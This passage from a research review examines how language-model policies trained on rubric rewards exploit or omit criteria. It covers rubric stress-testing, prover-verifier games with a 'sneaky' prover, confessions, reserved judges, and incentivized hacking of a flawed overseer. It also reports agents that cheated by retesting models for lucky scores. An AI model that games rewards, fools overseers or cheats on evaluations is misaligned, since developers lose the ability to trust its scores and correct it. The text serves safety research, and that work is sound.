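MetaRubric clearly beat GRPO, but switching to Dr. GRPO gave nearly as large a gain. The differences between MetaRubric and Dr. GRPO are all below one point, and each comes from a single training run. Removing the evidence checks lowered the 4-billion-parameter policy's score by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. A policy trained on the final rubric from the start scored 9.0, below the 10.6 from ordinary training. Fan and Yoon conclude that the order of the revisions matters,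 because criteria that help late in training may be less useful at the beginning.

### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can also look for loopholes in a rubric before a policy finds them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model attacks the rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

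The method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps up to seven times:

1. The attacker writes an answer and names the defect in it.
2. The verifier checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate judge checks that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric, and the verifier checks that the bad answer now loses marks.
5. A reviewer checks that the revision targets the defect and leaves other valid criteria intact.

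The process stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. For the fever question, the attacker could write the calm reply from the first section, and the repair could add the criterion about urgent care. RubricArmor can therefore address both missing criteria, which allow substitution, and vague criteria, which allow exploitation.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt scored the better answer higher in 70.1% of pairs, with ties counting as half. The repaired rubrics did so in 77.1%, and the best competing method in 74.0%. The average number of criteria barely changed.

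Accuracy rose by 7.0 points when the attacker wrote out bad answers, but by only 1.6 points when it just described possible defects. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that models are better at judging individual items than at listing all the right ones. A concrete bad answer gives a judge something specific to inspect, in place of an open-ended search for missing criteria.

They then trained three small policies on 2,000 chat requests. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates after the correction for length.

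| Policy | Untrained | Rubrics written in one attempt | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

The advantage over the best competing method shrinks to almost nothing for the strongest policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe these results as indirect evidence against reward hacking because they didn't track how often the trained policies exploited the rubrics. The same language model also served as the attacker, the judge and the reviewer, so a defect it doesn't recognize would pass every step.

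### Criteria written during training

Rubric repairs made before training can't cover every habit that a policy will develop. Rezaei and colleagues instead added new criteria at every training step. Their method compares the current policy's answers with those of a control model, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Eight comparisons per prompt yield about eight new criteria, which are added to the human-written ones. Typical additions penalized excessive detail or rewarded advice a reader could act on.

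They justify this with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training. If $g_U$ is the average direction in which training would move the policy under the full set of true criteria, and $g_R$ is the direction under the rubric, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert \le \sqrt{E\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. Halving the missing weight halves the largest possible error, though the actual error may shrink by less. The proof assumes that the existing criteria are valid and correctly judged, so it offers no protection against a bad new criterion.

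The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The universal requirements are a fixed set of criteria that apply to every prompt.

| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With universal requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| With new criteria, compared with untrained model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
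| With new criteria, compared with previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The new criteria gave a large advantage before the correction, but afterward they were at most 3.5 points better than human-written rubrics alone and about a point better than universal requirements.

This method is weak at catching omissions. o3-mini is instructed to base every new criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge, so if both answers leave out when a feverish baby needs a doctor, comparing them won't reveal the omission. A comparison with the untrained model can still catch a warning that training has removed, but a comparison with the previous step's policy would probably miss one that disappeared gradually or long ago.

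*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by giving the rubric writer, a language model, outside information. The policy being trained searches the web and writes long research reports. Before training, the rubric writer uses search results to write criteria for each question, so the criteria can require facts that are missing from all of the policy's reports. During training, it adds criteria based on the policy's latest reports and search results. Some of these reward newly discovered information, and others penalize tricks such as copying passages word for word to make citations look precise.

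Initial criteria based on search results gave an average benchmark score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for criteria written without a search. Removing the criteria added during training lowered scores by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training continued. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always lead to higher benchmark scores.

To limit the cost, they kept only the added criteria on which the reports' scores differed most and discarded any on which all reports scored the same. Identical scores can't affect a GRPO update, because they give no report an advantage. But if every report omits the same thing, this rule also discards a new criterion that checks for it, and the policy has no incentive to fix the omission unless the starting criteria cover it.

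### Solutions that a small model can check

An earlier design changed the answers so that a weak checker could find their flaws. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained three models. A small verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

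As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the sneaky prover's less accurately. The decline for the sneaky prover resembles what Wen and colleagues found when the reward was human approval. Rewarding a model for convincing a checker makes its work easier to judge only if the reward also requires the work to be correct.

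That requirement limits the method to tasks where developers know the right answer during training. The method addresses exploitation of a weak checker, but a label of "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't show whether medical advice left out a warning. Later methods that set models against each other, such as RLAC and prover-estimator debate, relax the need for a known answer, but they also focus on false claims.

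### Asking the policy what it left out

A policy can sometimes identify a flaw that its critic can't find. Greenblatt's models, for example, reported problems only after he asked. Training a policy to report such flaws unprompted could therefore expose some omissions without a better critic.

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and others, 2025) tested a separate reward for honesty. According to a summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper on a related method, the model writes its main answer and then a confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well the main answer did. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour that the researchers were looking for.

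Separating the rewards is essential. Suppose the fever answer scores 0.72 on its rubric and the policy can detect that it left out the urgent-care advice. If admitting the omission lowered that score, the policy would get more reward by not mentioning it. If the confession has its own reward, the answer keeps its 0.72 and admitting the omission adds to the total. A developer who later used confessions to lower the main reward would bring back the incentive to hide flaws.

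The honesty reward still needs a judge. Confirming an admitted omission is fairly easy, because the admission identifies what to check. But if the policy reports no omissions, the judge has to find any without help, which Fox and colleagues' judges did badly. Such a judge can reward true admissions but will often fail to penalize omissions that the policy doesn't admit. Rewarding each true admission could also lead to long lists of trivial ones.

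Confessions can't reveal flaws that the policy can't detect. If it hasn't learned when a fever is dangerous in a young baby, it can't report leaving that information out. Nor can it report a misleading emphasis or a poor plan that it would rate as acceptable. A low rate of missed misbehaviour doesn't measure these cases, because researchers can count a missed confession only when they already know about the flaw.

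The confessions method trains the same weights that produce the main answers, so training for honest reports could also change those answers. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a small set of added weights to produce the honest reports. These weights are switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training them can't affect it.

### Few direct tests of omissions

The gains below are measured in points against the nearest ordinary reward in the same study. The benchmarks differ, so a larger gain doesn't mean a better method.

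| Method | Flaw it targets | Gain | Reference judge | Extent of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Undeserved credit | 0 to 7.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Three policy sizes, and a second team |
| Separate contests | Neglect of some criteria | 1.9 to 9.0 | Model judges and an answer key | One policy size, three subjects |
| Remainder of preference score | Missing criteria | 12.2, mostly from the preference score | Model judge of whole answers | One policy size, chat only |
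| MetaRubric | Credit for missing content | 2.5 to 3.2 | GPT-5.5 | Three text policies, one run each |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | 0.7 to 6.2 | GPT-4.1 | Three policies |
| New criteria from comparisons | Missing criteria | 2.4 to 3.5 | Model judge, corrected for length | One policy size |
| New criteria in DR Tulu | Missing criteria and new tricks | Up to 2 | Model judges with rubrics | One policy size |
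| Prover-verifier games | Errors that are hard to check | No comparable figure | People with limited time | One study |
| Confessions | Flaws the policy knows about | No comparable figure | Known misbehaviour | Similar methods from other groups |

MetaRubric comes closest to a direct test of omissions in trained policies. On HealthBench-Hard, the small model that took the quiz read the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers and got 34.9% of the questions right after MetaRubric's training, compared with 31.1% after ordinary training and 29.5% with no training. The other two policies improved by similar amounts. Because the training reward included the same kind of quiz, these scores could rise more than the general completeness of the answers. Most of the facts were still missing or too unclear for the small model to use.

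Rubric Dropout provides weaker evidence of this kind. With half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter policy met 64.8% of the science criteria about limitations, up from 52.4%, and 44.0% of the medical criteria about context, up from 31.3%. These criteria often cover things that a careless answer leaves out. But the 4-billion-parameter policy showed almost no change on either, and both results are rubric scores.

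None of these studies measured misleading emphasis or poor overall plans separately. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare whole answers, so either a better plan or a more attractive format can raise their scores. The appropriateness score used to test ProRubric's grouped criteria measures strategy more directly, but nobody has yet reported it for dropout, separate contests or repaired rubrics.

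## Measures kept out of training

Researchers could compare the reward changes in the previous section only because they had a measure that the policy never trained on. The training reward can keep rising while quality falls. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that KL divergence, the other curve developers usually watch, can stay within its normal limits as this happens.

A judge kept out of training can reveal the decline even if it isn't very accurate. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores up or down by the same amount. A constant shift can't make one judge's scores rise while another's fall, so if they diverge, training has changed something the two judges score differently.

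The reserved judge may still be wrong, because its bias can depend on something that training changes. If a judge penalizes long answers more than readers do, its scores will fall as answers get longer, even if readers are satisfied. The two judges of the rubric-trained science answers disagreed in roughly this way. A divergence is therefore a reason to have experts read the outputs.

### How a reserved measure wears out

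A measure kept out of the reward can still lose its value if developers use it to choose among training runs, because this is a slow way of training on the measure. Suppose a developer trains twenty equally good policies and keeps the one that scores highest on a reserved measure, whose random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the chosen policy's score will be about 3.7 points too high. If the measure also has a blind spot, the developer will tend to choose policies whose scores benefit from it.

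Adjusting a judge to fit a few examples causes a similar problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers tuned a judge on 15 software projects until it agreed with human labels on 12 of them (80%). On the full set of 54 projects, it agreed on 28 (51.9%). If those 28 included the same 12, the judge agreed with people on only 16 of the other 39.

A reserved judge is also of little use if it misses the same flaws as the training critic. Bowkis and colleagues warn about correlated mistakes, so a judge from another developer is the safer choice, though it may have learned from much of the same text. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked once a policy trained against it, and that monitors with random errors remained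 more effective.

Finally, a measure hidden from the policy may resemble the training reward so closely that the same shortcut passes both. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting cheating on programming tasks, checks programs with hidden tests as well as visible ones. In three cases, poorly chosen tests let a coding agent pass both sets with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem.

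### Train on a good test or save it

Keeping a measure out of training means giving up the improvement it could bring as part of the reward. If a judge can recognize buried advice, adding that judge to the reward might stop the policy from burying advice. Xia and colleagues got most of their improvement on chat requests by adding a preference model to the reward.

The forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for keeping alignment tests out of training. These tests check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, but the reasoning applies to any test of quality.

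Suppose 100 training recipes would produce 10 aligned models and 90 misaligned ones, and a test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only after training, 9 models of each kind pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Now suppose the reward penalizes failing the test, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. Training will probably make that change and leave the models misaligned. Almost every model then passes, so a model that passes has only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

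The 50% figure holds only if the developer can discard models that fail. Since 82 of the 100 models fail, getting one that passes takes between five and six runs on average. Aligned models also can't be too rare, and the test can't be too weak. The post gives an example where only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others. A pass then raises the chance that a model is aligned to only 2%.

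The recipes must also succeed or fail independently. A commenter objected that they probably don't, because alignment may be easy enough for many recipes to work or hard enough for almost none to. In an extreme example, there is a 10% chance that every recipe works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the results cancel out and the second model's chance of being aligned is back to 10%. The post's author replied that the method matters only when some recipes work and others don't, but expected that to be true even if alignment is fairly easy.

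Another commenter argued that neither training on a test nor reserving it is always better. Bayes' rule shows what the choice depends on:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

Training on the test usually makes a pass less informative, which lowers the first factor on the right. It may also produce more good models, which raises the second. In the example, the first factor falls from 9 to 1, so training on the test would be better only if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. If the test were harder to fake, a smaller improvement would be enough. A developer who can afford only one run also has less reason to keep a test out of training, since the developer can't replace a model that fails it.

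A developer with two good measures can train on one and reserve the other. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, for example, added a small Llama judge to their factuality reward and kept GPT-4o out of it. This approach works only if the two measures miss different flaws, which is hard to establish without a third measure.

### Answers with and without the rubric

Reference judges are expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tested a measure they call the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. It compares how the policy answers with and without access to the rubric.

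At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy with the rubric present and with it removed. The gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{i,j}) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{i,j})\right]$$

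Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of answers per prompt, and $o_{i,j}$ is an answer. $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the answer's average log-probability per token with the rubric, and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is the same quantity without it. If these averages were −0.8 and −1.1, the gap would be −0.3, and a typical token would be about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. As the gap approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric come to resemble those it writes with it.

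In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from the reference panel of three frontier models. Two curves that rise and then level off will correlate highly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, even in the runs with the weak verifier, where the panel's score had already begun to fall.

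The measure also worked for larger policies trained with the weak verifier. The gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the policy with 14 billion parameters, and 75 steps apart for the one with 32 billion. Across the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below its highest value, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The benefit was small because the panel's score declined only slightly after its peak.

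The gap could also close if the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in both weak-verifier runs, and the panel's scores for those answers stayed high. In medicine, they ranged from 0.75 to 0.83. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, about twice the best score the trained policy reached without it.

The gap can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't identify a flaw. It is a single average over every token of every answer, so it wouldn't distinguish a missing warning from a misspelled drug name. It also uses the rubric as its standard. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges who couldn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers, even though the gap kept closing until near the end of training. A developer who relied on the gap alone would have kept training the policy as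 its answers got longer and less accurate.

### Rewarding a policy for fooling its overseer

A reserved measure can also help developers test a critic before relying on it. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment that gives a policy extra reward for outputs that a flawed overseer rates highly but a better one, the reference overseer, rates poorly. The extra reward has an effect only when the two overseers disagree, and it then encourages the policy to find outputs that only the flawed overseer rates highly. Ordinary training might find such outputs too, but only as a side effect of seeking a high score.

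The task is a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The policy, built on Llama-2-7B, gives a clue, and a fixed program picks words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping when it picks a forbidden one. The true score is the number of good words picked before that. The overseers are also programs, and one ignores two of the four forbidden words, much as a reviewer might overlook a serious problem.

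When this overseer scored clues without help, the policy's true score averaged 2.78 without the extra incentive and 1.73 with it, although the overseer's own estimate stayed at 4 or above. In another version, the policy listed its target words, and a critic trained alongside it pointed out forbidden words that the program would pick too early. The extra incentive then lowered the true score only slightly, from 2.95 to 2.87. The critic gave less protection when the overseer underestimated how similar some forbidden words were to the clue, because the overseer might then dismiss a correct objection.

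If a policy with this incentive still does well by the reference overseer's standard, a policy of similar ability is unlikely to find a serious blind spot in ordinary training, though a stronger one might. A simple search that tried random clues and kept the best was much more sensitive to the incentive than the trained policy was. With the overseer that ignored two forbidden words, the search's true score fell from 2.16 to 1.12.

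The game may also make critics look better than they would when judging essays or medical advice, where a critic can win with a persuasive but mistaken complaint. A commenter noted that the best possible objection in the game always names the forbidden word that determines the true score, so such a complaint can't win.

A developer could train a throwaway medical-advice model to score high on the rubric but low on separate criteria written by physicians. If the model learned to leave out when a feverish baby needs a doctor, and its rubric score barely dropped, the developer could fix the rubric before training a model for release. The developer would then need to check the revised rubric against new criteria, because the old ones were used to revise it.

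### Tasks with known answers

All these checks need a reference that is better than the training critic. Even experts often misjudge AI safety research, so for that field Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on substitute tasks with known answers.

Some work is easy only for specialists to judge. Researchers can ask non-specialists to judge it with a critic's help, then use a specialist's verdict to check whether the help made them more accurate. *FindTheFlaws* suits such tests because it contains expert-marked errors. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research completed after the model's training data cutoff. An agent would receive the notes and code from partway through a project and continue the work, and researchers would compare its progress with the original team's.

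They propose a third exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This would show which errors each kind of review misses, including errors in how the papers fit together. However, planted errors may differ from those that training produces, as McAleese and colleagues found with planted bugs.

Research tasks with known answers become less reliable as tests over time, because a newer model's training data may include the completed project, and the project's published conclusion may turn out to be wrong. Success on these tasks also doesn't prove that a method will work on research whose answer nobody knows.

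### When benchmarks decide

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) shows what researchers can achieve when a measure already exists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. They judged the methods by benchmark results, so an agent couldn't succeed by writing a persuasive report.

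The researchers used three layers of measures. In the first, the agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, without seeing the test questions. The second was another benchmark, which the agents didn't know about and the researchers used to choose a method for further testing. The third was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents conversations that might provoke the behaviour and scores what happens. The researchers didn't use Petri to choose methods in this part of the study.

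For all ten behaviours, the method that scored best on the benchmarks the agents optimized also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods improved Petri scores in almost every comparison. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result didn't carry over, which suggests that it mattered to optimize a variety of benchmarks.

The study also illustrates how selecting on a measure makes it less reliable. Chen and colleagues note that the agents' best score for a behaviour is biased upward because it was the highest of about 150. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent exploited this bias by retesting the same model for another chance at a high score. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its behaviour.

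In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Petri scores determined the winner. The winner scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Petri was the target of this search, the 65% needs confirmation from another measure. Petri also used a Claude model as both auditor and judge, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

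A check can also fail because it is too small. To protect general ability, the researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop on any of three tests, each with 200 or 300 questions. With so few questions, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points to count. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but every method passed. If rises and falls were equally likely and the results independent, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in 1,000 times. The methods shared test questions and some starting models, so the results weren't fully independent, but the pattern still suggests a real loss that the separate checks missed.

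These results cover behaviours that existing benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Chen and colleagues say the results may not extend to the hard-to-judge research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### Two hundred answers before and after

For an omission or a misleading emphasis, the best available reference is often an expert who reads the answers. The cost depends on how small a change the audit must detect. To compare a flaw rate of $p_1$ before training with $p_2$ after it, the number of answers needed from each checkpoint is approximately

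$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

With the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided test, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. If serious omissions rise from 10% of answers to 20%, then

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.09+0.16)}{0.10^2} = 196$$

An evaluator would therefore need about 200 answers from before training and 200 from after it. Auditing all 400 would take about 333 hours at 50 minutes each, the median time for McAleese and colleagues' code reviews. With one expert per answer, this would cost about $50,000 at $150 an hour, the rate that Chen and colleagues paid experienced researchers.

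Smaller changes take many more answers to detect. A rise from 10% to 15% requires about 680 answers from each checkpoint. Experts also miss some serious omissions. If they notice only half, a true rise from 10% to 20% looks like a rise from 5% to 10%, and the audit needs about 430 answers from each checkpoint.

Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because some prompts tend to produce omissions under any policy. Suppose training fixes a serious omission on 2% of prompts and introduces one on 12%. The rate of serious omissions rises by 10 points, and about 110 prompts, each answered by both checkpoints, would be enough to detect the increase.

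An evaluator could run such an audit on 200 prompts not used in training or in choosing the checkpoint. Before reading the answers, experts would list what a good answer to each prompt must contain, since critics find more omissions when they work from a list. They would then read both checkpoints' answers in random order, without seeing the training rubric or knowing which checkpoint produced each answer. They would count local and non-local flaws separately, rate how serious each flaw is, and say which answer they would rather give the user.

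Counting local and non-local flaws separately matters because the total can be misleading. The table shows two invented outcomes in which each non-local flaw is assumed to do as much damage as five local ones.

| Result for 200 answers | Local flaws | Non-local flaws | Non-local share | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 25% | 160 |
| After training, outcome A | 15 | 18 | 55% | 105 |
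| After training, outcome B | 15 | 40 | 73% | 215 |

The total number of flaws falls in both outcomes, and the non-local share rises. Concentration alone would produce outcome A, in which the answers have improved. In outcome B, non-local flaws have doubled and the answers do more damage than before, so substitution or exploitation must also have occurred. The evaluator could distinguish between these two by checking how the training critic scored the flawed answers. If the critic gave credit for a warning that wasn't there, the policy may have exploited the critic. If no criterion mentioned the warning, substitution is more likely.

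The developer could then add the missing criteria to the rubric and train again. The next audit would need new prompts, because the old ones would have helped shape the reward.
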